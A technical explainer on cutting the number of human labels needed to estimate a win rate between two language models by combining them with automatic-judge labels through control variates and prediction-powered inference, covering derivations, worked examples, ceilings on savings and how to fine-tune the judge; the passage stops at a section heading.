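# Fine-tuning an automatic judge on human preferences to reduce the human labels an evaluation needs

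## Estimating a win rate from a few human labels and many judge labels

Developers who want to know which of two language models people prefer usually measure a win rate. Both models respond to each prompt in a set, and a person compares the two responses side by side and picks the better one. The human label, z, is 1 if the person prefers the first model's response, 0 if the person prefers the second's, and 0.5 for a tie. The win rate is the average of z, so a win rate of 0.5 means the two models are level. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) defines the win rate as the expected label when the prompt is drawn at random from the set and each model samples a fresh response.

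Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and asking a product's active users for feedback too often annoys them. A reliable win rate also requires many labels. For two evenly matched models without ties, the standard error of a win rate from k labels is √(0.25/k), which is 5 percentage points at 100 labels and 2.5 points at 400. Halving the error requires four times as many labels.

For *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a website where people submit a data-analysis task and vote between two models' finished reports. In four months they collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so an even spread would give each pair about 31 votes, and its estimated win rate a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Sun and colleagues use their votes more efficiently by fitting one ranking to all the pairs at once, but anyone who wanted the win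 rate of one particular pair would have very few votes to estimate it from.

### Automatic judges

The cheap alternative to human labels is a judge, a model that predicts the human label. Its output, ẑ, is a number from 0 to 1. Two kinds of judge are common.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model, such as GPT-4, that takes the prompt and both responses as input and outputs which response is better. This output converts directly to 1, 0 or 0.5.

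A reward model works on one response at a time. It reads a prompt and a response and gives out a single number, the reward, which is higher for responses that people are likely to favour. To compare two responses, the evaluator computes both rewards, r₁ and r₂, and turns them into a preference probability with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

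ẑ = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Only the gap between the rewards matters. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 for the first response gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. (Leaderboards use the same formula at another level: Sun and colleagues give each *model* a strength and fit the strengths to the votes. A reward model scores each *response*.)

### Why the judge's average is not enough

A judge can label thousands of pairs for little money, but the average of its labels is usually a biased estimate of the win rate because its mistakes rarely cancel out.

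Suppose a judge agrees with people 90% of the time when they prefer the first model's response, but only 70% of the time when they prefer the second's. Suppose also that the models are evenly matched and that there are 1,000 prompts with no ties. The judge correctly picks the first model in 450 of the 500 pairs where people prefer it, and wrongly picks it in 150 of the other 500. The judge's labels therefore give the first model a win rate of 600 out of 1,000, or 0.60, when the true rate is 0.50.

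The judge's error also depends on the true win rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses these same error rates for judging single answers as correct or incorrect, and the same arithmetic applies to win rates. The judge's average is too high when the true value is below 0.75 and too low when it is above. A true win rate of 0.30 comes out as 0.48, and one of 0.90 comes out as 0.84. Adding more prompts narrows the error bars but doesn't correct this error.

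Real judges differ from people in systematic ways. Sun and colleagues had three judges label 500 of their pairs. People chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the judges did on average, while the judges more often chose analyses with more tool calls and more generated files. If one model produces more figures and the other makes more tool calls, the judges' average will be biased toward the second model.

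### Building the corrected estimate

The control-variate estimate keeps the human labels in charge and uses the judge only to reduce their noise. It takes four steps.

1. Run the judge on every pair in a large pool of N items and average its labels. Call this J(N).
2. Draw k items at random from the pool, have people label them, and average the human labels. Call this H.
3. Average the judge's labels on those same k items. Call this J(k).
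4. Compute the estimate:

estimate = H − λ × [J(k) − J(N)]

The bracket measures how unusual the k items are, and the coefficient λ sets how much that changes the estimate. If the judge's average is higher on the k items than on the whole pool, those items probably happen to favor the first model and H is probably too high, so the formula lowers it. The formula raises H if the judge's average on the k items is lower than on the pool.

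Now for the bias. Write p for the true win rate and μ for the judge's true average, which may be nowhere near p. The expected value of H is p. Since the k items are a random draw from the pool, the expected values of J(k) and J(N) are both μ. The expected value of the estimate is therefore

p − λ × (μ − μ) = p

for any fixed λ. The judge's bias sits in both terms of the bracket and drops out, and the argument never uses the judge's accuracy. It does use two other things. λ must not depend on the k human labels, and neither may the judge. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, accordingly require a prediction rule that is independent of the data, for instance one trained on other data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes the same point: bad predictions only fail to help, but validity still depends on generating them independently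 of the labelled data.

The best λ is the one that makes the estimate least noisy. Suppose that the pool is so much larger than k that J(N) is practically equal to μ. The estimate is then an average of k independent terms of the form z − λ(ẑ − μ), and each has variance

Var(z) − 2λ Cov(z, ẑ) + λ² Var(ẑ)

As λ changes, this traces a parabola. At λ = 0 it equals Var(z), the variance of a human label with no help from a judge. Setting the derivative to zero gives the lowest point:

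best λ = Cov(z, ẑ) / Var(ẑ)

Putting that value back in leaves Var(z) − Cov(z, ẑ)² / Var(ẑ). The correlation ρ between human and judge labels satisfies ρ² = Cov(z, ẑ)² / (Var(z) Var(ẑ)), so the minimum is

(1 − ρ²) × Var(z)

Using the judge's labels thus reduces the variance by a fraction ρ², so the evaluator needs about that fraction fewer human labels for the same precision.

The parabola is symmetric, so the variance returns to Var(z) at twice the best λ and exceeds it at any larger λ. If the best λ is positive but below 0.5, an evaluator who always uses λ = 1 therefore gets an estimate with higher variance than human labels alone would give.

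Of the judge's properties, only its correlation with the human labels affects how many labels it saves. Adding 0.2 to every judge label raises J(k) and J(N) equally, so the estimate stays the same, and doubling the spread of the judge labels only halves the best λ. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) use the same kind of estimator to compare translation systems in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, and point out that even a metric that is negatively correlated with human judgment saves labels, because λ then turns negative. By contrast, a judge that outputs 0.6 for every pair when the true win rate is 0.6 has exactly the right average but is useless as a control variate, because its output gives no information about which items people will label 1 and which 0.

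### Ten items by hand

Suppose a judge has labelled 1,000 pairs, with an average label of 0.57, and people have labelled ten of those pairs. The human labels average 0.60, and the judge's labels on the same ten average 0.65. The last two columns contain the values used to calculate λ.

| Item | z | ẑ | z − 0.60 | ẑ − 0.65 | Product | (ẑ − 0.65)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
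| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.85 | −0.60 | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.65 | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.35 | −0.60 | −0.30 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.60 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
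| Sum | 6 | 6.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Covariance and variance are these two sums divided by the same number, which cancels, so λ = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The estimate is

0.60 − 0.75 × (0.65 − 0.57) = 0.54

The human labels alone give a win rate of 0.60 and the judge alone gives 0.57. The corrected estimate is lower than both because the first model does better on the ten human-labelled items than on the whole pool, and the judge's labels on those items favour the first model by about five points more than the human labels do.

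The squared deviations of the human labels sum to 2.4 (six times 0.16 plus four times 0.36), so the squared correlation is ρ² = 0.60² / (0.80 × 2.4) = 0.19, and ρ is about 0.43. The judge is clearly wrong on items 6 and 7 and leans the wrong way on item 8, but with a well-chosen λ it would still reduce the variance by nearly a fifth.

λ is the slope of the least-squares line through the ten points, with ẑ on the horizontal axis and z on the vertical. The line passes through the point of averages, (0.65, 0.60), and the estimate is its height at ẑ = 0.57, the pool average.

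Ten labels are too few in practice because the estimate of λ also comes from them and is therefore noisy. *Control Variates Techniques for Monte Carlo Simulation* (Szechtman, 2003) shows that, with one control variate and normally distributed data, estimating λ from k labels multiplies the variance by (k − 2)/(k − 3). This factor is 1.14 at ten labels, which would cancel more than half of this example's gain, and 1.01 at a hundred. Preference labels are not normally distributed, so the formula is only a rough guide.

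Computing λ from the same labels also breaks the condition that λ be fixed, which adds a small bias to the estimate that shrinks in proportion to 1/k. Zhou and colleagues ignore this bias, as is usual. They also checked its effect by repeatedly drawing samples from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of human votes between models. The average squared error fell to nearly zero as the number of human labels grew, whereas a large bias that persisted would have kept it well above zero.

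### Where the method comes from

Control variates are an old tool of computer simulation. Lavenberg and Welch (1981) surveyed the method in *A Perspective on the Use of Control Variables to Increase the Efficiency*, and Szechtman credits them with its first complete and rigorous exposition. In one of Szechtman's examples, an analyst prices an option on a share with changing volatility by simulating the share price. The analyst uses the same random numbers to simulate a simpler share with constant volatility, whose option price has an exact formula. If the simulated price of the simpler option is too high, the price of the other option is probably too high as well, and the analyst corrects for it. In estimating a win rate, the judge's labels have the same role as the simpler option. There is no formula for their true average, but running the judge on a large pool gives a close enough estimate.

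The same idea reached machine learning under the name of prediction-powered inference (PPI). For an average, the version of Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues starts from the judge's mean on the unlabelled items and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled ones, which they call the rectifier. In the symbols used above, that is

J(unlabelled) − [J(k) − H] = H − 1 × [J(k) − J(unlabelled)]

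This is the control-variate estimate with λ = 1, which the paper traces to the difference estimator of survey sampling. With λ fixed at 1, a poor judge can make the estimate worse than using human labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) removes this weakness by choosing λ from the data. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) applies PPI++ to the evaluation of AI models and explains λ as a discount on the synthetic labels, which count fully at λ = 1 and are ignored at λ = 0.

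The PPI++ formula also divides the best λ by 1 + n/N, where n is the number of labelled items and N counts only the *unlabelled* ones. This factor is needed because PPI++ compares J(k) with the judge's mean on the unlabelled items, whereas the estimate above uses the judge's mean on the whole pool, which includes the k labelled items. Using the whole pool makes the bracket slightly smaller and λ correspondingly larger, so their product is the same.

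Another correction uses the judge's error rates. In the earlier example, someone who knows that the judge is right on 90% of true wins and 70% of true losses can recover the true win rate from the judge's average of 0.60: (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50. Lee and colleagues recommend this method, which Rogan and Gladen introduced in 1978, because it stays unbiased when the human-labelled items are a different mix from the rest, as long as the error rates hold. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has the smaller variance in large samples when the labelled items are a random draw. An evaluator who picks the k items at random from the pool doesn't need protection against a different mix, so PPI is the better choice here. Chen and colleagues also show that for yes-or-no labels, tuning λ already gains all the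 precision the judge's labels can provide. If the judge gives graded scores, fitting a curve instead of a straight line may improve precision a little more.

Past that point, a lower variance requires more human labels or a better judge. Because the variance depends on the factor 1 − ρ², a better judge is one whose labels correlate more strongly with the human labels across items. A judge can learn this from human preferences, and Chatbot Arena and similar collections already hold thousands of human labels on older models. Those labels cannot be counted in the win rate of a new model pair, since they concern other responses, but they can be used to fine-tune the judge that labels the new pair. Zhou and colleagues did this with a reward model of 8 billion parameters, and its average saving on Chatbot Arena rose from 8.3% to 24.8% of the human labels. The fine-tuned judge's own average was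 still a poor estimate of the win rate, but that bias cancels in the corrected estimate.

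## How many labels a given correlation saves

Since the judge cuts the variance by a fraction ρ² when the pool is very large, the number of human labels that match M human-only labels is

k = (1 − ρ²) × M

| Correlation ρ | Saving ρ² | Labels that match 1,000 human-only labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 910 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 750 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 510 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 190 |

The share of labels saved is the square of the correlation ρ, so a weak judge saves few labels. A correlation of 0.3 saves only one label in eleven, and halving the labels requires a correlation of 0.71. The same increase in correlation also saves more labels when the correlation is already high. Raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.4 saves another 70 labels in 1,000, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 saves another 170. The average savings that Zhou and colleagues measured before and after fine-tuning correspond to correlations of about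 0.29 and 0.50.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, recommend the same rule for planning studies and test it on blood-pressure readings from a US health survey. To detect a difference of 4 mmHg with 80% probability, a study without predictions needs 187 readings. A model that predicts blood pressure from age, sex, race and body measurements had a ρ² of 0.26, so the rule gives 138. The exact calculation, with a pool of 2,000 people whose blood pressure was not measured, gives 142. In samples of that size drawn from held-out data, the test detected the difference 81% of the time.

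### When the pool is small

The rule assumes that J(N), the judge's average on the pool, equals its true average μ. On a small pool J(N) has a sampling error of its own. Suppose the N items are a random draw from all the prompts and responses that could occur, and the evaluator wants the win rate on that whole distribution. The estimate is H − λ × [J(k) − J(N)], and its variance depends on three quantities:

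Var(H) = Var(z) / k

Var(J(k) − J(N)) = Var(ẑ) × (1/k − 1/N)

Cov(H, J(k) − J(N)) = Cov(z, ẑ) × (1/k − 1/N)

The term 1/N appears because the k items are part of the pool, so J(k) and J(N) partly move together. Combining the three gives

Var(z)/k − [2λ Cov(z, ẑ) − λ² Var(ẑ)] × (1/k − 1/N)

Only the square bracket contains λ, so the best λ is the same as before, Cov(z, ẑ) / Var(ẑ). At that value the bracket equals ρ² Var(z), and the variance is

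Var(z)/k × [1 − ρ²(1 − k/N)]

The same expression is easier to interpret in the form Var(z) × [(1 − ρ²)/k + ρ²/N]. The judge accounts for a share ρ² of the variation in the human labels. The estimate averages that part over all N items and the rest over only the k items that people labelled.

Setting the variance equal to Var(z)/M gives the number of human labels that match M human-only labels:

k = M(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²M/N)

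Here is the result for M = 1,000, with the fine-tuned judge of Zhou and colleagues (ρ² = 0.248) and with a much better one:

| Pool size N | Labels needed at ρ² = 0.248 | Labels needed at ρ² = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 752 | 190 |
| 10,000 | 771 | 207 |
| 2,000 | 858 | 319 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last row shows no saving, because people would have to label the whole pool. J(k) would then equal J(N), and the correction would be zero. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) also note in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* that without extra items scored only by the automatic metric, the best estimator is the plain average of the human labels.

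The size of the unlabelled pool matters more with a good judge than with a poor one. Shrinking a very large pool to 2,000 items raises the number of human labels required by 14% for the weaker judge in the table and by 68% for the stronger one. Chen, Guo and Li give a more extreme example, in which experts label pancreatic cells as one of two types. Without predictions, the study requires 785 labels. A predictor based on a single gene reached a ρ² of 0.97, which by the simple rule should reduce this to about 24, but with only 500 unlabelled cells the plan still required 325.

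The evaluator gets a fraction 1 − k/N of the full reduction in variance, where k of the N items have human labels. That fraction is half with one unlabelled item for every labelled one, 91% with ten and 95% with twenty. In Chen, Guo and Li's simulations, the gains levelled off at 10 to 20 unlabelled items per label. Judge labels cost little, but every extra item also needs a response from each of the two models, so there is little reason to make the pool much larger.

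Zhou and colleagues state the saving without a pool-size term. According to part 3 of their Proposition 4.1, an evaluator with n items can label (1 − ρ²)n of them and get the same variance as from labelling all n. The proof assumes μ is known, but their algorithm estimates it by averaging the judge's labels over the same n items. For the win rate on the whole prompt distribution, the last row of the table covers this case, and the saving is zero. The proposition is a good approximation if μ is estimated from a much larger pool.

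The factor 1 − ρ² is also exact when the evaluator only wants the pool's own average, such as the win rate on a benchmark's fixed questions, because J(N) is then the judge's true average by definition. (If nobody labels an item twice, human-only estimates also become more precise as M approaches N, and the number of labels needed again follows the formula for k.) Zhou and colleagues estimated an average of this kind, taking the average of all human labels on a model pair as the true win rate. When they plotted the error of human-only evaluation with its label counts reduced by the average saving, the curve coincided with the control-variate curve. This is good evidence for the ρ² rule, but the test could not have revealed the loss from a small pool.

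### The cost of estimating λ

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that when λ is estimated from the same k labels and the data are normally distributed, the judge helps only if the size of its correlation exceeds 1/√(k − 2). Below that threshold, the corrected estimate is noisier than one from the human labels alone. The threshold is 0.24 at 20 labels and 0.10 at 100, and a judge with a correlation of 0.29 starts to help at about 14 labels.

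Error bars are a bigger problem when labels are few. The usual formula treats λ as fixed, so it always gives a narrower interval than human labels alone would, even when the judge has made the estimate worse. Mani and colleagues tested the formula with predictions from the protein-structure model AlphaFold, which had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. At 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. An evaluator can avoid this problem by splitting the labels in half, estimating λ on each half and applying it to the other. This raises the threshold to 1/√(k/2 − 2), or 0.35 at 20 labels.

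### Why agreement is the wrong measure

Agreement, the share of items on which the judge and a person pick the same response, is a poor guide to how many human labels a judge saves, though people who test judges usually report it. Suppose one model wins 90% of its comparisons with another. A judge that always picks the stronger model agrees with people 90% of the time, but it saves no labels because its output never varies.

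A judge whose output varies can be just as useless. If people prefer the stronger model on 90% of items and the judge picks it on a random 90%, the judge's average is right and it agrees with people 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but its correlation with their labels is zero. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that an unbiased judge can have zero correlation at every agreement rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%.

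When there are no ties and the judge outputs only 0 or 1, two rates and the win rate p determine ρ². Let c₁ be the share of items on which the judge is right when people prefer the first response, and c₀ the share when they prefer the second. The judge's average is μ = p c₁ + (1 − p)(1 − c₀), and

ρ² = p(1 − p)(c₁ + c₀ − 1)² / (μ(1 − μ))

Take a judge with c₁ = 0.9 and c₀ = 0.7 and compare it with the one that always picks the stronger model:

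| Win rate p | Judge | Agreement | ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | c₁ = 0.9, c₀ = 0.7 | 80% | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | c₁ = 0.9, c₀ = 0.7 | 88% | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | Always picks the stronger model | 90% | 0 |

Raw agreement can go up while the saving goes down. The average of c₁ and c₀ is a better summary, because a judge can't raise it by always picking the favourite. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at least 4p(1 − p)(c₁ + c₀ − 1)², and in their experiments the true saving was usually close to this lower limit. The error-rate correction that Rogan and Gladen introduced also depends on c₁ and c₀. Lee and colleagues find that it has lower variance than human-only evaluation only for some combinations of c₁, c₀ and p.

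Other popular measures of accuracy have the same weakness. Chen, Guo and Li estimated how many skin images show melanoma in a collection where only 1.8% do. Their best classifier scored a random melanoma image higher than a random harmless one 83% of the time, but its ρ² was below 0.05, and it reduced the required labels only from 1,334 to 1,296.

Agreement figures also tend to combine many model pairs. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with these people 85% of the time, but its agreement on individual model pairs ranged from about 70% when the two models were similar in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better.

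For evenly matched models and a judge that picks each side equally often, the formula above reduces to ρ = 2 × agreement − 1. An agreement of 85% would then save 49% of the labels, but 70% would save only 16%. Evaluators need the most labels for closely matched models, so the lower figure is more relevant. It is also closer to the average saving of about 12% that Zhou and colleagues measured for GPT-4 on individual MT-Bench pairs.

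### The ceiling from human disagreement

Even a perfect judge cannot save every label, because people disagree. We define q as the share of people who would prefer the first response on a given item, ignoring ties. It is 0 or 1 when everyone agrees and 0.5 when people are evenly divided, in which case no judge can predict the next person's choice better than chance.

The variance of a human label has two parts:

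Var(z) = Var(q) + average of q(1 − q)

The first part comes from differences between items, which a judge can predict. The second comes from differences between people looking at the same item, which a judge cannot predict because its only input is the item. The highest possible ρ² is therefore Var(q) / Var(z), which a judge reaches if it outputs q.

Nobody observes q directly, but the agreement between two people reveals enough about it. Two randomly chosen people both prefer the first response with probability q², and both prefer the second with probability (1 − q)². Their overall agreement rate is

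a = average of [q² + (1 − q)²] = 1 − 2 × average of q(1 − q)

so the unpredictable part of the variance is (1 − a)/2. Without ties Var(z) is p(1 − p), which gives

highest ρ² = 1 − (1 − a) / (2p(1 − p))

For a balanced win rate, p = 0.5, this is simply 2a − 1.

On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that two people agreed on 81% of non-tied votes about the first answer in a conversation and 82% about the second. At a balanced win rate, a judge could then save at most 62% to 64% of the labels. The limit for a close pair is probably lower, since these figures include lopsided pairs, on which people agree more easily. If people agreed only 70% of the time on a close pair, no judge could save more than 40% of the labels. When ties count as a third possible answer, human agreement falls to 63% and 67%, though the formula for this limit doesn't apply directly to that case.

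GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, more often than people agreed with each other. A judge can do this without exceeding the ceiling on ρ². Suppose that on every item 90% of people prefer one response, and that each model is the favourite on half the items. Two people then agree 82% of the time, while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random person 90% of the time. This judge's ρ² is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, which equals the ceiling, 2 × 0.82 − 1.

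An evaluator could raise ρ² by having several people label each item and averaging their answers, but this wouldn't reduce the total number of labels needed. As long as unlabelled items remain, labelling a new item reduces the variance at least as much as getting a second label for an old one.

Chaganty and colleagues measured the noise in human judgments and the quality of automatic metrics. They collected 10,000 human judgments of machine-written summaries and answers to questions, and used standard metrics such as ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference text, as control variates. This reduced the number of human labels needed by only 7% to 13%. The metrics ranked whole systems well but did much worse on individual items. On one question-answering system, ROUGE's item-level correlation with human judgment was 0.31.

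Their formula looks different from the ρ² rule because it uses the metric's correlation with the average judgment of many people. They define γ as the variance between people divided by the variance of these averages. Squaring their correlation and dividing by 1 + γ gives the ρ² for a single human label, so a metric that correlated perfectly with the average judgment would save 1/(1 + γ) of the labels. When people rated the overall quality of a summary on a three-point scale, γ was 1.00, so a metric could save at most 50% of the labels. For the correctness of an answer, γ was 0.95 and the maximum saving was 51%.

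When people instead edited the summary until it was good, and the score was the number of edits, γ fell to 0.36 and the ceiling rose to 74%. Clearer tasks can thus save labels without any change to the judge. But editing cost about $0.40 per summary instead of $0.15, and an edit count doesn't measure quite the same thing as a rating.

Chaganty and colleagues also simulated removing each of the two obstacles separately. With noiseless human judgments, the existing metrics would have saved 30% to 41% of the labels. With a perfect metric and the usual human noise, the saving would have been 58% to 86%. The second range is probably too optimistic, and most of it lies above the ceilings that the paper's own values of γ imply. The "perfect metric" was the average judgment of the same two or three people whose labels it had to predict, so it contained some of their noise.

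### The ceiling for judges weaker than the model

Dorner and colleagues derive another limit, for cases where the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. In their setting, the model gets a true score of 1 or 0 on each item, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the evaluator wants to estimate its average score, b. When two models are compared without ties, the score is z and b is the win rate p.

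Their Theorem 5 shows that when the judge also outputs 1 or 0 and the labelled items are a random draw, no unbiased estimator that uses only these scores can have a lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ. The judge can therefore multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), however many items it labels. The theorem doesn't cover estimators that also use the content of the prompts, or methods that choose which items people label.

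By Theorem 6, ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's agreement with the true scores is at least 0.5 and at most b. Together, the two theorems imply that such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

Theorem 10 extends the limit to judges that output any number from 0 to 1. It requires recalibrating the judge first. For example, if 70% of the items with a certain output have a true score of 1, that output becomes 0.7. The soft agreement, S, is the average probability that the recalibrated judge gives to the true score. If S is at most b, then ρ² is again at most 0.5. For these judges, Dorner and colleagues prove the factor-of-two limit only for the PPI estimator.

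The proof of Theorem 10 is short. A recalibrated output ẑ is the actual probability of a score of 1, so the judge's average squared error is the average of ẑ(1 − ẑ), which equals (1 − S)/2. Dividing by the variance of the scores gives the share the judge leaves unexplained:

ρ² = 1 − (1 − S) / (2b(1 − b))

This is the formula for the human-disagreement ceiling, with S in place of a. If S is at most b, then ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b). This limit approaches one half only when the model is nearly perfect. For a model that scores 0.8, a judge that is no better than the model can save at most 37.5% of the human labels.

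The limit on the saving rises gradually as the judge improves. If the judge makes at least half as many mistakes as the model, it can save at most 75% of the labels. In a two-class task where the model is right on every item that the judge gets right, and on some others, the judge can save at most one ninth.

In experiments with leading models of 2024, Dorner and colleagues replaced the answer key of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with the judge's own answers. The gain stayed below a factor of two, often far below, except when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They then used the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer instead of its single choice. This raised the gain in every case, to slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge. The gain stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge,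 and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker.

On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the gain approached two for some models but never reached it. That is far more than the 12% saving on individual pairs, and the set-up probably explains much of the difference. Dorner and colleagues combined each model's comparisons with all its opponents, so a judge could raise its correlation just by recognizing weak opponents. They also dropped ties and used the experts' majority vote, which removes some of the human disagreement.

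Fine-tuning can take a judge outside the scope of Theorem 6, which only covers judges up to a certain level of agreement with people. In a comparison between two models, that level can be low. It is the agreement a judge would reach by always picking the stronger model, which equals that model's win rate, b. A judge therefore needs more than 55% agreement to fall outside the theorem when the win rate is 0.55, and more than 90%, which is much harder, when it is 0.90. Dorner and colleagues expect gains above a factor of two where there is plenty of data to train a specialized evaluator.

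Theorem 5 still applies to a fine-tuned judge, because fine-tuning changes the saving only by changing ρ². Fine-tuning also cannot remove the disagreement between people, which limits the saving. In a balanced pair, a judge can save more than half the labels only if two people agree more than 75% of the time.

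## Training the judge

Fine-tuning should raise the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels within each model pair.

### The best possible judge

An item x is a prompt with its two responses. Its expected human label m(x) is the average label it would get if a very large number of people compared the responses. Without ties, m(x) is the share q of people who prefer the first response.

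Any single human label differs from m only through the luck of who happened to label the item. This luck averages zero on every item, so it can't correlate with a judge whose only input is the item. Therefore Cov(z, ẑ) = Cov(m, ẑ), and

ρ² = Corr(m, ẑ)² × Var(m) / Var(z)

The ratio Var(m)/Var(z) is the ceiling set by human disagreement, which training can't change. Corr(m, ẑ)² reaches its maximum of 1 when ẑ is a straight-line function of m. A judge that outputs the expected human label, m, is therefore optimal, and so is one that outputs 0.2 + 0.5m.

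*Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives the same target from general theory by showing that PPI attains the lowest possible large-sample variance when the predictions match the conditional expectation of the label.

A judge whose output rises with m along a curve rather than a straight line saves fewer labels than it could. Recalibration fixes this by replacing each output with the average human label on items that got that output. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2025), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, show that no other function of the judge's output gives a lower variance. For a judge that outputs 1, 0.5 or 0, recalibration helps unless the average human label on its ties is exactly halfway between the averages on its wins and its losses. The gain is often small. When Ji and colleagues used GPT-4o mini's politeness ratings of online requests, recalibration saved 3% to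 7% of the labels that PPI++ needed.

### Probabilities and hard verdicts

Rounding a probability to 1 or 0 is a more harmful distortion. Suppose a model pair has four equally common kinds of item, on which 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of people prefer the first response. A judge that outputs these shares has a ρ² of 0.34. If it rounds them to 1, 1, 0 and 0, it still agrees with people 75% of the time, but its ρ² falls to 0.25 because it now treats a 60:40 item like a 90:10 one. Rounding raises ρ only when the judge's degree of confidence is mostly noise.

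A prompted judge usually returns a verdict, but many models also expose the probabilities of the words they could have output. Dividing the probability of "first" by the combined probability of "first" and "second" gives a graded label. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) applies this formula to yes-or-no verdicts on correctness and calls the verdict alone a "one-bit degradation" of the probability.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested judges that score each response from 1 to 9. On MT-Bench, they compared the judges' preferences with the average of several human votes. Using the mean of the score distribution instead of the most likely score reduced squared error from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o and from 0.142 to 0.104 for Llama 3.1 8B.

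Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict can destroy the information in its verdict distribution. When GPT-4o picked the better of two MT-Bench responses, the average standard deviation of that distribution was 0.114 without reasoning and 0.012 with it. The reasoning has already committed the model to one response by the time it gives its verdict. Smaller models often needed reasoning to compare two responses directly, but did better without it when they scored each response separately.

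### Which human labels to use

The judge can be trained on old comparisons, which are free but contain responses from other models, or on new labels for the target pair, which cover the responses being evaluated but are expensive. A new label used for training also can't be used in the correction without special precautions.

Who supplies the training labels also matters, because the expected label m is an average over a particular population. A judge trained on the votes of anonymous website visitors will predict those visitors' preferences. If medical experts supply the correction labels, the difference between the two groups' preferences may vary from item to item, which lowers ρ.

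A judge can be trained on labels from a stronger AI model, which cost less than human labels. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, fine-tuned judges of 7 to 33 billion parameters on up to 100,000 judgments by GPT-4. The judges improved with model size and data, and reached over 90% agreement with GPT-4. But a judge that copied GPT-4 perfectly would save only as many human labels as GPT-4 does, about 12% in the tests of Zhou and colleagues. Fine-tuning on human labels can produce a judge that saves more.

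### Ties and several annotators per item

Zhou and colleagues drop ties from the training data but count them as 0.5 in the win rate. The judge then learns a slightly different quantity from the one it should predict. Let t be the probability of a tie on an item, and c the probability that the first response wins if there is no tie. Training without ties aims at c, while the expected label is

m = 0.5 + (1 − t)(c − 0.5)

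If t were the same on every item, m would be a straight-line function of c and dropping ties would do no harm, but t varies between items. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined 3,000 votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and found that draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones.

The loss is probably small, though. Suppose c is 0.8 or 0.2, t is 0.1 or 0.5, and all four combinations are equally common. Even with this fivefold difference in tie rates, a judge that outputs c achieves 92% of the saving that a judge that outputs m does.

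Ties are easy to keep in the training data, because the usual training losses accept 0.5 as a target. Chatbot Arena also counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes. A more elaborate method gives ties their own probability. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) trains language models on preferences this way, using Rao and Kupper's and Davidson's extensions of the Bradley–Terry formula. In both extensions, a tie is most likely when the rewards are close. A judge trained this way should output the probability of a win plus half the probability of a tie.

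If several people have labelled an item, the training target should be the average of their labels. A majority vote turns a 60:40 split into a 1, which teaches the judge to give hard verdicts. If the labels haven't been collected yet, labelling many items once is probably better than labelling a few items several times, as an experiment described below suggests.

### The base judge

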